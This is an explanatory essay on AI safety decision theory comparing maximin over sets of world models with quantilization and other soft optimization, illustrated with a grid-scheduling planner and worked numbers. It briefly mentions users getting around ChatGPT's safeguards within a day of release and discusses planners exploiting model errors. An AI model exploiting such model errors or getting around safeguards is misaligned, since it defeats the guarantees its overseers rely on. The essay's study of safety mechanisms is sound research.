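# Worst-case reasoning over sets of world models compared with soft optimization

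## How a planner goes wrong when its world model is wrong

A planner is a program that predicts the results of many possible plans and picks the one whose predicted results score best. It makes these predictions with a world model, a mathematical description of what follows from each plan or action. Worst-case reasoning over sets of world models and soft optimization are two ways to limit the damage when those predictions are wrong. Worst-case reasoning began in statistics and economics, and soft optimization began in AI safety research. Both are relevant to anyone who wants mathematical guarantees for powerful AI systems.

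### What a safety proof covers

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) coined the term "guaranteed-safe AI" for a family of proposals for AI systems with numerical safety guarantees, comparable to those society expects of aircraft and nuclear plants. They argue that testing alone cannot supply such guarantees because testers may miss failures. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

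The proposals share three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. One example would be a system that plans a country's electricity supply, deciding each afternoon which power stations will run the next day and how much capacity will stand in reserve. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lists energy grid balancing as a possible application. The world model covers demand, weather, breakdowns and the flow of power through the lines. The safety specification states precisely which results are acceptable, for instance that the chance of a forced power cut the next day stays below one in ten thousand. The verifier checks a schedule against the specification and issues a guarantee, in the strongest case a formal proof that the schedule meets the specification inside the model.

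The guarantee applies only to the model. Suppose the model gives a power line a limit of 500 megawatts, but on a very hot day the real line can carry only 430. A schedule that sends 480 megawatts down the line passes verification with a valid proof, and the line still fails. The proof assumes that the model matches the real grid, and the verifier cannot check that assumption because it works only with the model, the specification and the plan.

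Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people have to show the world model meets their definition, which requires it to cover every future effect that bears on the specification and to err on the side of caution where feasible. Ammann concludes that as proving grows in scale, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, so humans most need to audit those.

A safety guarantee can account for doubt about the model by including the probability that the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple version: if the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each time step, then a plan proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a grid model that goes wrong in at most one hour per thousand, this lower bound is 97.6 per cent for one day and about 49 per cent for thirty days. The value of ε has to come from outside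 the proof.

The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, objects that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety rests on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI that could reliably carry out elaborate, dangerous plans would itself show that accurate models are possible. However, such a model might exist only inside the AI, where no auditor can read it. The first reply is a fair answer to someone who would rather rely on tests, but it leaves open what a planner should do about the beliefs that turn out false.

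A wrong model is a different fault from a wrong specification. If the specification omits hospitals, the planner may cut off a hospital even though it predicts every consequence correctly. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the two faults so that nobody blames an inaccurate model for a missing objective or credits a complete objective when the predictions are bad.

### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

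There are different kinds of prediction error. *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, 2023) separates risk, model ambiguity and model misspecification, and each has a clear counterpart in electricity planning.

Risk is randomness with known probabilities, such as a gas plant that breaks down on one day in two hundred. One good probabilistic model is enough for the planner to handle it. The planner cannot tell whether the plant will break down tomorrow, but it can calculate how much reserve brings the chance of a shortage below the limit, and over many days the actual frequencies will roughly match the calculated ones.

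Now suppose the planner has two models of demand in a heatwave. One predicts a peak of 41 gigawatts and the other 44, so a schedule with 43 gigawatts of capacity is adequate under the first and fails under the second. The planner faces ambiguity, which *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) defines as doubt about which member of a stated set is correct, assuming that one of them is. A Bayesian would give each model a probability, say 70 and 30 per cent, which would turn the doubt into one more risk. The planner could instead assign no probabilities, in which case its uncertainty is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

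People have long disputed whether it is ever reasonable to decline to settle on a single probability. The standard case in favour is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes. The urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "not red" to betting on "not blue". No single assignment of probabilities fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. A set of assignments can fit both. Suppose the chance of blue could be anywhere from zero to two thirds, and the person judges each bet by its worst case. Red then scores one third and blue scores zero, while "not red" scores two thirds and "not blue" scores one third. Not everyone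 chooses this way, and some theorists attribute the pattern to suspicion of whoever is offering the bet.

Misspecification is the case in which the truth lies outside the stated set. For example, the planner schedules 45 gigawatts, enough for both demand models, but the power fails because the network's voltage rises too high, and neither model includes voltage. Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 in what the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E called the first blackout caused by overvoltage, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring, coordination* (2026). The association's experts traced it to many interacting factors. Engineers understood overvoltage long before 2025, but a model that tracks only whether generation matches demand has no variable for it, and a modeller who chose which causes to include by studying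 past blackouts would have missed it.

In learning theory, realizability is the assumption that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses, which rules out misspecification. Many guarantees depend on it, including that the agent's beliefs will settle on the truth given enough informative data. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that an agent in the real world cannot count on realizability. The agent is part of the world and therefore smaller than it, so it cannot store an exact model of the whole, and its hypotheses do not include the true one. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, make a similar complaint about decision theory. They liken the correct model to the phoenix, which everyone says exists but nobody can find, and note that theorists since Abraham Wald (1950) have often assumed that the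 decision maker's models include it.

### Why selection makes error worse

A planner that chooses the plan with the highest estimated value tends to choose one it has overestimated. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose three schedules would each save £10 million, and the planner's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of £1 million. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages £10.85 million, so the operator should expect the chosen schedule to save £850,000 less than estimated. The expected shortfall is £1.03 million with four schedules and £1.54 million with ten.

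Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces the general argument in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The plan with the highest estimate has at least as high an estimate as the plan with the highest true value, and is worth no more. Its overestimate (the estimate minus the true value) is therefore at least as large. Because the estimates are unbiased, the overestimate for the plan with the highest true value averages zero, so the overestimate for the plan with the highest estimate averages zero or more.

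Real differences between plans weaken the effect. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three plans whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. The expected disappointment falls to 0.54 standard deviations, and the planner finds the best plan 73 per cent of the time. When the true values lie three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98 per cent. Errors common to all the plans, such as overstating the saving from every schedule by the same amount, do not affect the choice because they leave the ranking unchanged.

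A plan can turn out worse than predicted and still have been the right choice. The three schedules above were equally good, so the operator lost nothing by taking the one that looked best. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, attributes the problem to the over-optimistic estimate, not the choice. That is still a serious problem for safety, because a guarantee based on an over-optimistic estimate is too strong. The choice itself also gets worse when the estimates for some plans have much larger errors than others.

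Suppose the planner compares ten familiar schedules with ten unusual ones. Each familiar schedule is worth £10 million, and years of records keep the errors in the planner's estimates to a standard deviation of £0.1 million. Each unusual schedule is worth £8 million, and the errors have a standard deviation of £2 million. The highest estimate among the unusual schedules averages about £11 million, and it exceeds every familiar schedule's estimate nearly four times in five. The planner therefore gets about £8.4 million on average, less than the £9 million it would average by choosing at random.

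*Search or Scoring?* (2026), a study of planners that use learned visual world models, derives both outcomes from one analysis. When the model's errors are small, the plan with the lowest predicted cost is close to the best available. When they are large and there are many candidates, that plan tends to be the one whose cost the model underestimates most. The bound on the loss grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it rises slowly even when a planner searches through millions. But the result assumes that the errors average zero, have thin tails and are unrelated to the real costs. These assumptions are hardest to defend for schedules that nobody has ever run.

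Ordinary checks may not reveal that a model is wrong. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate, stable and calibrated, and the historical data come from random assignment. Optimizing against this model still leads to a choice whose predicted value is comparable to the best achievable but whose real value is zero. The optimizer selects a choice from a region where data are sparse and the model is wrong, while the model's good accuracy score comes from other regions. Measuring the error rate ε in a safety guarantee on ordinary days can likewise reveal little about the one schedule that a planner has picked out of a million.

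Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as noisy and combining it with a prior expectation, so that the least reliable estimates shrink the most. In the example of the twenty schedules, suppose the prior average is £9 million with a standard deviation of £1 million. An unusual schedule with an estimate of £11 million then shrinks to £9.4 million, a familiar one at £10.1 million hardly moves, and the planner chooses correctly. Ben-Haim accepts that this removes the curse but asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from, since they are also a model. The planner may well have them for plant breakdowns, but it has no error distribution to correct for an effect that no stated model contains.

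### Two responses

One response is to plan with a set of models instead of a single one. The planner assigns no probabilities among the models and chooses the plan with the best guaranteed value, a rule called maximin. If an unusual schedule does very well under one model and very badly under another, the planner judges it by the second. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a related approach to human behaviour, which nobody can model exactly. In their proposal, the world model specifies a class of ways people might act, and the verifier has to check the specification against each one. Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, is a theory of learning and acting in which each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. Part of its appeal is that a set can contain the true distribution even if nobody has specified that distribution, just as "a peak between 41 and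 44 gigawatts" contains 42.7.

Soft optimization covers any rule that leaves the model as it is but limits how far selection moves from a base distribution of plans people already trust, such as experienced operators' past schedules. A quantilizer, for example, samples at random from the higher-scoring part of that distribution instead of taking the single best plan. This gives up some gains, because the plan that looks best sometimes is. But the planner seldom picks a rare schedule that scores well only because the model is wrong, and nobody needs to know in advance what the error would be. This protection depends on the base distribution, so if the operators' habits are dangerous, the sampled plans will be too.

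Worst-case reasoning and soft selection overlap more than their descriptions suggest. For almost any unusual plan, a large enough set of models will contain one in which that plan goes badly. A planner that reasons from the worst case may therefore stay close to familiar plans without any separate limit on its search, in which case soft selection would add nothing. However, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that plain worst-case choice over a stated set is neutral towards misspecification, meaning that it makes no allowance for a truth outside the set. It remains unclear whether a set of models that people could actually write down would make soft selection unnecessary, or whether some error would always remain that only a limit on selection could guard against.

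## Choosing the plan with the best guaranteed value

A planner that does not assign probabilities to its models still needs a number to rank plans by. Worst-case reasoning derives that number from a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. "Convex" means the set contains every weighted average of its members, and "closed" means it includes its boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion.

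Suppose peak demand in a heatwave will be either 41 or 44 gigawatts, and the planner puts the chance of the higher peak, p, between 0.1 and 0.4. The credal set is that interval. A lean schedule saves £10 million if the peak is 41 gigawatts and loses £20 million if it is 44, so its expected value in millions of pounds is 10 − 30p, which falls from £7 million at p = 0.1 to −£2 million at p = 0.4. A full schedule saves £3 million either way.

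The lower expectation of a plan is the smallest expected value that any distribution in the set gives it. For a plan a, a credal set C and a utility function U,

L(a) = min { E_P[U(a)] : P in C },

where E_P is the average under the distribution P. Maximin is the rule that picks the plan with the highest L(a). Here the lean schedule has a lower expectation of −2 and the full schedule has 3, so maximin picks the full one. A Bayesian who settled on p = 0.2 would expect £4 million from the lean schedule and pick that instead. The lean schedule is the better choice whenever p is below about 0.23.

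The worst distribution can differ from plan to plan, as it does for the bets on blue and "not blue" in Ellsberg's urn. Adding weighted averages of the models to the set doesn't change a plan's lower expectation, because an average of expected values is never below the smallest of them. A planner with a finite list of models therefore only has to check those models.

### What the axioms assume

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; journal version 1989) gives the standard justification for judging a plan by its lower expectation. It starts from a second experiment of Ellsberg's, with two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and urn B holds black and red balls in unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a ball wins $100. People tend to be indifferent between the colours within each urn but prefer either bet on urn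 A to either bet on urn B. As with the marbles, a credal set fits this pattern and no single probability does, since indifference between the colours in urn B would make each of them 50 per cent likely, as in urn A. If the share of black balls in urn B could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent, each bet on urn B has a lower expectation of $40, against $50 for urn A.

Their theorem concerns preferences among acts, where an act assigns a lottery with known odds to each state of the world. Four of the six axioms are common in decision theory. The person can rank any two acts, and the ranking is transitive. If one act ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is better than it and some mixture is worse. An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The person prefers at least one act to another.

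Under the axiom of uncertainty aversion, hedging between two equally good acts by mixing them must be at least as good as choosing either one. For example, each of the two bets on urn B has an unknown chance of winning, but if a fair coin decides between them, the chance is 50 per cent whatever the urn contains.

Classical expected utility theory rules out a strict preference for that mixture. Its independence axiom requires that two equally good acts stay equally good when each is mixed with the same third act. If the third act is the bet on red, mixing red with red leaves a bet on red, worth $40 at worst, whereas mixing black with red gives a guaranteed 50 per cent chance of winning, worth $50. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore weaken the axiom to "certainty-independence", in which the third act must give the same lottery in every state. Such an act cannot offset the weaknesses of another,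 so the person has no reason to change the ranking.

All the axioms apart from the one about indifference hold exactly when the person ranks acts by their smallest expected utility over some closed convex set of distributions. Adding that axiom makes the set unique. The proof builds this credal set from the person's preferences. For each act, it finds a distribution under which that act's expected utility equals the value the person puts on it, and every other act's expected utility is at least the value the person puts on that other act. The credal set consists of these distributions and their weighted averages, together with the boundary of the set they form.

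This gives maximin a clear meaning but only limited support. The set in the theorem is whatever set reproduces the person's choices, and the axioms don't guarantee that it contains the true distribution. The uncertainty aversion axiom also assumes a preference for hedging, so someone who sees no reason to hedge has no reason to accept it. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that the set can also be read as the possible distributions in a statistical problem. The axioms then imply the worst-case criterion that Wald proposed in 1950 for cases where the statistician has no prior.

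### A coin rigged against the bettor

In July 2026 David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, offered an example in which he thinks relying on any single probability distribution leads to a bad choice. A bettor knows that a coin is biased by more than five percentage points, but not in which direction. The bettor can bet on heads, on tails, or on a fair twenty-sided die showing 12 or more, which has probability 0.45.

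If a powerful predictor has rigged the coin to land against whichever side the bettor chooses, both coin bets are certain to lose and the die is the right choice. But whatever probability the bettor gives to heads, one of the coin bets looks better than the die, because either heads or tails has a probability of at least 0.5. Maximin correctly chooses the die. The less likely side of the coin comes up with a probability below 0.45, and the bettor does not know which side that is, so each coin bet has a lower expectation below 0.45.

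Several readers objected that a probability distribution can handle the case if it covers how the coin behaves as well as how it lands. One possible behaviour is that the coin lands opposite to the bet. A bettor who is certain of this gives both coin bets no chance of winning and the die a 0.45 chance. A bettor who is less certain might give this behaviour probability r and otherwise regard heads and tails as equally likely. Each coin bet then wins with probability (1 − r)/2, so the die is better if r exceeds 0.1.

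Dalrymple replied that the bettor would then have a different probability of heads for each bet, which is not a single distribution over the outcome of the coin. That is true, but the objection still holds for choice, because a Bayesian who asks "what happens if I do this?" can choose the die. The example shows that a single probability of heads can't describe the coin if it ignores the bettor's action. The credal set's remaining advantage is practical, since the bettor does not have to think of the rigging in advance or give it a probability.

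The answer can change again if the bettor may randomize, for example by tossing a separate fair coin to choose between heads and tails. If the predictor must set the rigged coin's bias before that toss, the bettor wins with probability 0.5 whatever the bias, and the die is the worse choice. If the predictor can foresee the toss, the bettor always loses on the coin and should take the die.

### When maximin randomizes

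The same thing happens with plans. Suppose a planner has two models and three plans, with these payoffs:

| Plan | Under model 1 | Under model 2 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A with probability 4/9, B with probability 5/9 | 4.44 | 4.44 | 4.44 |

If the planner must choose a single plan, maximin picks C. If it can instead choose A with probability w and B otherwise, its expected payoff is 10w under model 1 and 8(1 − w) under model 2. Raising w increases the first payoff and decreases the second, so the guarantee is highest where the two are equal, at w = 4/9. This mixture guarantees an expected payoff of 40/9, or about 4.44, which is more than C guarantees.

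No other mixture guarantees more, because the credal set includes the distribution that gives model 1 probability 4/9. Under that distribution, A and B are each worth 4.44 and C is worth 4, so no mixture of the three is worth more than 4.44.

This calculation assumes that the same model is true for both plans. The set is coupled, meaning that lowering one action's value limits how far the others' values can be lowered. Putting more weight on model 2 lowers A's value but raises B's. Gilboa and Schmeidler's mixtures have the same feature, because the contents of the urn don't depend on how the coin lands.

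In an action-by-action set, each action has its own worst case. The worst case for A can be model 2 while the worst case for B is model 1, so each yields 0 and the mixture guarantees 4/9 × 0 + 5/9 × 0 = 0. C still yields 4, so it has the best guaranteed value. In general, the lower expectation of a mixture over such a set is the weighted average of the lower expectations of its plans, so it is never higher than the best of them.

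Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, describe the same contrast for systems that move at random between states, with odds that depend on the action. Action-by-action sets, which they call (s, a)-rectangular, always allow a best policy that never randomizes, but with sets that link the actions available in a state, every best policy may have to randomize. Their own sets let the odds for each action depart from a best estimate, but link the actions by capping the sum of these departures.

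When a budget limits the total loss across plans, spreading over several plans can guarantee more than committing to one. Suppose two schedules are each worth 10 on the best estimate, and the worst case can lower their values by 4 in total. Committing to one schedule guarantees only 6. Choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected value of 8, because any division of the 4 lowers the average by 2. If the worst case could lower each schedule's value by 4, the coin would also guarantee only 6. Such budgets are one reason a quantilizer's spread over many plans can itself have the best guaranteed value.

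The planner has to choose the shape of the set to fit the facts. Peak demand in a heatwave is the same whichever schedule the operator runs, so models of demand belong in a coupled set. An action-by-action set is more suitable if each unusual schedule depends on its own untested equipment, since all of them could fail, or if an opponent sees the result of the planner's random draw before acting. Infra-Bayesian theory allows for the second case by treating the use of a random number generator as an ordinary action whose result the environment may influence. Ho and colleagues observe that linking the actions makes a policy less conservative and typically improves its performance, for instance when the set is estimated from data. However, the improved guarantee is valid only if the actions really are linked.

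Even when the set is correctly coupled, the guaranteed 4.44 is an average. On any one day the planner runs either A or B, and it gets nothing if it draws the wrong one, whereas C yields 4 every time. An operator who needs an acceptable result every day would need to build that requirement into the utility function, because maximin over expected values does not ensure it.

### Grading the models

A credal set has a sharp edge. A distribution just inside it counts in full and one just outside does not count at all. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, replace the edge with a penalty. They score a plan by

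V(a) = min { E_P[U(a)] + c(P) },

where the minimum runs over all distributions and c(P) is large for implausible ones. An implausible distribution lowers the score only if it is bad enough for the plan to outweigh the penalty. Plain maximin is the special case in which c is zero inside the credal set and infinite outside it.

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced "multiplier preferences", which use a penalty based on one trusted distribution Q. The penalty for a distribution P is θ times the relative entropy of P with respect to Q, a standard measure of how far P departs from Q. A high θ expresses strong trust in Q, and an infinite θ gives ordinary expected utility.

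If Q gives the higher peak a probability of 0.2 in the heatwave example, then with full trust in Q the lean schedule is worth £4 million and the full one £3 million. With θ at £100 million, the lean schedule scores £3.24 million and still ranks higher. With θ at £30 million, it scores £1.14 million and the full schedule ranks higher.

Dalrymple applies the grading to beliefs. In his July 2026 proposal, a belief is a function that gives every probability distribution a level of inconsistency, from zero to infinity. To combine beliefs, one adds their levels. A credal set gives zero to the distributions inside it and infinity to those outside, so adding two credal sets leaves only the distributions they share. If the data fit none of the models well, the total stays high everywhere, which a planner could take as a sign that its whole set is wrong. Bayesian updating discards this information.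 One critic replied that a modeller must make far more choices to grade every possible distribution than to write down a probabilistic model, with less guidance on how to make them. Dalrymple sees the function as a common format into which more convenient modelling languages could be translated.

These refinements change how the planner scores plans, but it still picks the plan with the best score. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) shows that a person with multiplier preferences ranks acts the same way as someone who trusts Q completely, replaces each utility u with −exp(−u/θ), and maximizes the average. The softer treatment of models is therefore equivalent to maximizing under one model with extra aversion to risk.

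Grading can lead to randomizing when plans share the same uncertainty. At θ = 30, running the lean schedule with a probability of about 20 per cent and the full one otherwise scores 3.10, slightly more than the full schedule alone. This is hedging, as with plans A and B, and the probabilities are not based on which schedules operators trust. If each plan has its own separate models and penalties, the planner chooses a single plan with certainty, however gentle the grading. If that plan scores well only because the models have no variable for voltage, the grades cannot correct the score, because they apply to distributions over the outcomes that the models describe. The planner would still run the plan with certainty, whereas soft optimization would limit the probability of running it.

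### Does every plan look terrible?

Critics of maximin often say that it leads to paralysis. They argue that a set of world models wide enough to include the surprises people worry about will also contain a disaster for every plan, so the planner can only look for the least catastrophic option. One critic raises the same problem for safety guarantees, arguing that hardly any useful action has a low chance of harm whatever the world is like.

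A numerical example helps to separate two versions of this objection. Suppose the planner trusts its distribution with p = 0.2 but allows a 1 per cent chance that anything at all could happen, including a national blackout that costs £10 billion. Every schedule loses £100 million from its score. The lean schedule now scores about −96 and the full one about −97, so the lean schedule is still ahead. A disaster that threatens all plans equally does not change their ranking, so the planner can still choose between them, but the wider set has not made it any more cautious.

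Maximin leads to paralysis only if some option avoids the disaster. Suppose that, in the model, handing control back to human operators costs at most £5 million. A maximin planner will then hand back control every day, since −5 is better than −96. That may be sensible if the assumption is true. But if the operators can also cause a blackout, the planner has replaced one untested assumption with another.

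Kosoy's reply is that infra-Bayesianism does not assume the worst about everything. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she explained that an infra-Bayesian agent has many hypotheses, each of them a convex set, and gives the hypotheses ordinary prior probabilities. It takes the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages the results:

score of a = w₁L₁(a) + w₂L₂(a) + …,

where wᵢ is the prior probability of hypothesis i and Lᵢ(a) is the lower expectation under it. One can also choose a distribution from each set, average them with the same weights, and collect all the possible results into one large credal set. Maximin over that set gives the same scores.

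A hypothesis need only describe part of the world. Kosoy's example is an endless string of bits in which every second bit is zero. The hypothesis is the convex set of all distributions that make those bits zero. It leaves the other bits free, even if no computer could predict them. She argues that a Bayesian agent has to predict every bit, and is in effect certain that the whole world is simple enough for it to compute. An infra-Bayesian agent only has to assume that the world has some simple properties worth exploiting.

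Kosoy has answered the paralysis objection elsewhere. An agent need not assume that a person will have a stroke in the next few seconds, because one of its hypotheses can put an upper limit on that probability, and the agent can learn that the hypothesis holds. In her view, the agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn.

For the grid, such a hypothesis might limit the chance of a blackout under any familiar schedule to one in 100,000 per day and leave unfamiliar schedules unrestricted. If the full schedule is familiar, its lower expectation under this hypothesis is about £2.9 million, while an unfamiliar schedule scores minus £10 billion. If this hypothesis has a weight of 99 per cent and "anything can happen" has the remaining 1 per cent, the full schedule scores about minus £97 million and the unfamiliar one still scores minus £10 billion. The planner can therefore distinguish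 between its options, and it chooses the familiar schedule.

So the reply shows that a wide set need not make all plans look equally bad, but it depends on someone including a hypothesis that is both true and tight enough to be useful. If the hypothesis wrongly extends the limit to schedules that nobody has run, the planner may choose one of them because of a false guarantee. If the limit covers only familiar schedules, the planner may never find out that an unfamiliar one was better.

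### Other rules for the same set

The Hurwicz rule is an alternative for people who accept credal sets but find maximin too pessimistic. It scores a plan by t times its lowest expected value plus (1 − t) times its highest, where t is between 0 and 1. With t = 0.5, the three plans in the table score 5, 4 and 4, so the rule picks A, while maximin picks C.

Kosoy has shown that maximin can reproduce this choice with a smaller set. Kosoy takes the distribution under which the Hurwicz rule's chosen plan does best and moves every distribution in the set towards it, keeping a share t of the original. In the example, A does best under model 1, so the new set contains only distributions that give model 1 a probability of at least 0.5. Over this set, A guarantees 5, B guarantees 0 and C guarantees 4, so maximin picks A.

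The construction works in general because the plan's score in the new set equals its Hurwicz score, and no other plan scores more than its own Hurwicz score. Kosoy concludes that, roughly speaking, there is no need to study Hurwicz agents separately. One drawback is that the new set depends on the utility function as well as on the evidence, so two agents with the same information but different goals would need different sets.

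Kosoy has also asked which decision rules allow an agent to learn. For certain natural classes of hypotheses, an agent can come close to the best achievable score under maximin and under Hurwicz rules. It can also do so under rules that never score a larger set below a smaller one, although these rules assume that whatever is unknown will turn out in the agent's favor. A rule that adds up the worst cases of two different reward functions does not allow learning in general. Kosoy left open whether any other continuous rules do. If none do, learnability would be a new argument for maximin, independent of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms.

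Maximality is a more permissive rule. It rejects a plan only if some other plan has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. None of A, B and C beats another under every distribution, so the planner may choose any of them. If it can randomize over a coupled set, the mixture worth 4.44 under both models always beats C, so maximality rejects C. With a very wide set, maximality permits almost any plan, so it doesn't help a planner choose the one schedule it has to run tomorrow.

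Leonard Savage's minimax regret compares each plan with the best plan for the model that turns out to be true. In the table, A could fall short of the best by as much as 8, B by 10 and C by 6, so C has the smallest worst-case regret. A model in which all plans fail equally adds no regret to any of them. Dalrymple favours Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung's weighted version of this rule.

Regret depends on which plans are on the list, so adding a plan can change the planner's choice even if the planner doesn't choose the new plan. Adding a plan D that pays −5 under model 1 and 20 under model 2 makes the worst regrets 20 for A, 12 for B, 16 for C and 15 for D, and the planner switches from C to B. When a planner searches through millions of schedules, one schedule with an absurdly high payoff under one faulty model could change which of the others it chooses.

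## Sampling from the better part of a trusted distribution

Unlike maximin, a quantilizer keeps the ordinary estimates of the plans and changes how the planner chooses among them. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw many plans from the base distribution.
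2. Rank them by estimated utility.
3. Keep the top fraction q.
4. Pick one of these at random and run it.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *explained simply quantilizers* describes a modern version. A developer trains a language model to imitate trusted people, samples proposals from it, and rejects any that score below the chosen percentile.

With a short list of plans, the probabilities can be worked out exactly. Suppose operators choose among four kinds of schedule and q is 0.1:

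| Schedule | Base probability | Estimated saving (£ million) | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy imports | 0.02 | 14 | 0.2 |
| Lean reserve | 0.05 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Standard reserve | 0.33 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Full reserve | 0.60 | 7 | 0 |

The first two schedules account for 0.07 of the 0.1 probability in the top tenth, and the standard schedule supplies the other 0.03. Dividing each share by 0.1 gives the last column. If several plans tie at the cut-off, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the operators, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the plans they might use.

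### Taylor's bound

Let D(a) be the probability of plan a under the base distribution and S(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Taylor's bound is

E_S[c] ≤ E_D[c] / q.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 has an expected cost at most 100 times as high. These bounds hold even if nobody knows what the cost is or which plans incur it.

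The proof uses the inequality S(a) ≤ D(a)/q, which *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states as a lemma. It holds for every plan because a plan above the cut-off has probability exactly D(a)/q, a plan below it has probability zero, and a plan at the cut-off gets the remaining probability, which is never more than D(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over all plans gives the bound. The multiplication preserves the inequality only because c(a) is not negative.

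Among all rules that offer this guarantee for every possible cost, the quantilizer has the highest expected estimated utility. If a rule gave a plan more probability than D(a)/q, it would break the guarantee for a cost that falls entirely on that plan, so every rule with the guarantee must keep each plan's probability at or below this cap. The quantilizer maximizes expected estimated utility within the caps by filling the highest-ranked plan to its cap, then the next, until the probabilities add up to one. In the table, the first two schedules are at their caps, so the only possible change is to move probability to schedules with lower estimates.

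The quantilizer is optimal in estimated utility, but its true result can be worse than imitating the operators. Suppose the heavy-import schedule actually loses £20 million. The quantilizer's true average is then £5 million, compared with its estimated average of £11.8 million and the operators' average of £7.7 million. A maximizer is certain to run the heavy-import schedule and lose £20 million.

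### World-model error as the unknown cost

To apply the bound to a faulty world model, let the cost be the amount by which the model overestimates a plan, or zero if it doesn't. If the average overestimate under the base distribution is k, then

average true value ≥ average estimate − k/q,

where both averages are over the quantilizer's choices. Carey notes that another group independently rediscovered quantilization as a way to plan with a learned world model, where the score is the performance the model predicts.

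A maximizer needs a much stronger assumption than a quantilizer, which needs only a limit on the average error over plans that people already use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that if the estimated value of every available policy is off by at most ε, the policy with the highest estimate is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Tests on familiar plans cannot establish a limit that holds for every policy.

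Suppose that 1 plan in 10,000 under the base distribution exploits a modelling error, such as the power line's overstated limit. A planner that draws a million plans will draw about a hundred of them, and if their false savings put them at the top, a maximizer will run one. In the worst case for a quantilizer with q = 0.01, all the faulty plans rank in the top hundredth and make up 0.0001/0.01, or 1 per cent, of the plans it picks from, so its chance of running one is at most 1 per cent. With q = 0.001 the bound rises to 10 per cent, and with q = 0.0001 it reaches 100 per cent, which gives no protection.

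Whether a 1 per cent risk is acceptable depends on the damage. If an overloaded line costs £5 million to repair, the expected cost is at most £50,000 per choice. If the overload brings down the national grid at a cost of £10 billion, the expected cost could be £100 million per choice, and a daily planner makes that choice every day.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 also needs evidence. To be 95 per cent confident that faulty plans are no more common than that, an operator would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, or 82 years of daily schedules. Still, people can in principle measure this figure, because it is a frequency among ordinary plans.

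A smaller q raises the average estimate but also raises the possible error. Suppose estimated savings under the base distribution follow a normal curve with a mean of £10 million and a standard deviation of £1 million, and the average overestimate is £20,000. In millions of pounds:

| q | Average estimate | Largest average overestimate | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 0.02 | 9.98 |
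| 0.1 | 11.75 | 0.20 | 11.55 |
| 0.05 | 12.06 | 0.40 | 11.66 |
| 0.01 | 12.67 | 2.00 | 10.67 |
| 0.001 | 13.37 | 20.00 | −6.63 |

The best guarantee comes at q of about 0.05. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* explains how this depends on the available plans. If all plans have similar estimates, imitation is best because departing from the base distribution adds risk without any gain. Quantilization is worthwhile when some fairly common plans have much higher estimates than the average. The guaranteed average is a worst-case value over possible errors.

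### KL penalties and best-of-N sampling

A more common way to limit selection is to penalize the distance from the base distribution. Under KL regularization, the planner chooses the distribution S that maximizes

E_S[U] − β KL(S‖D),

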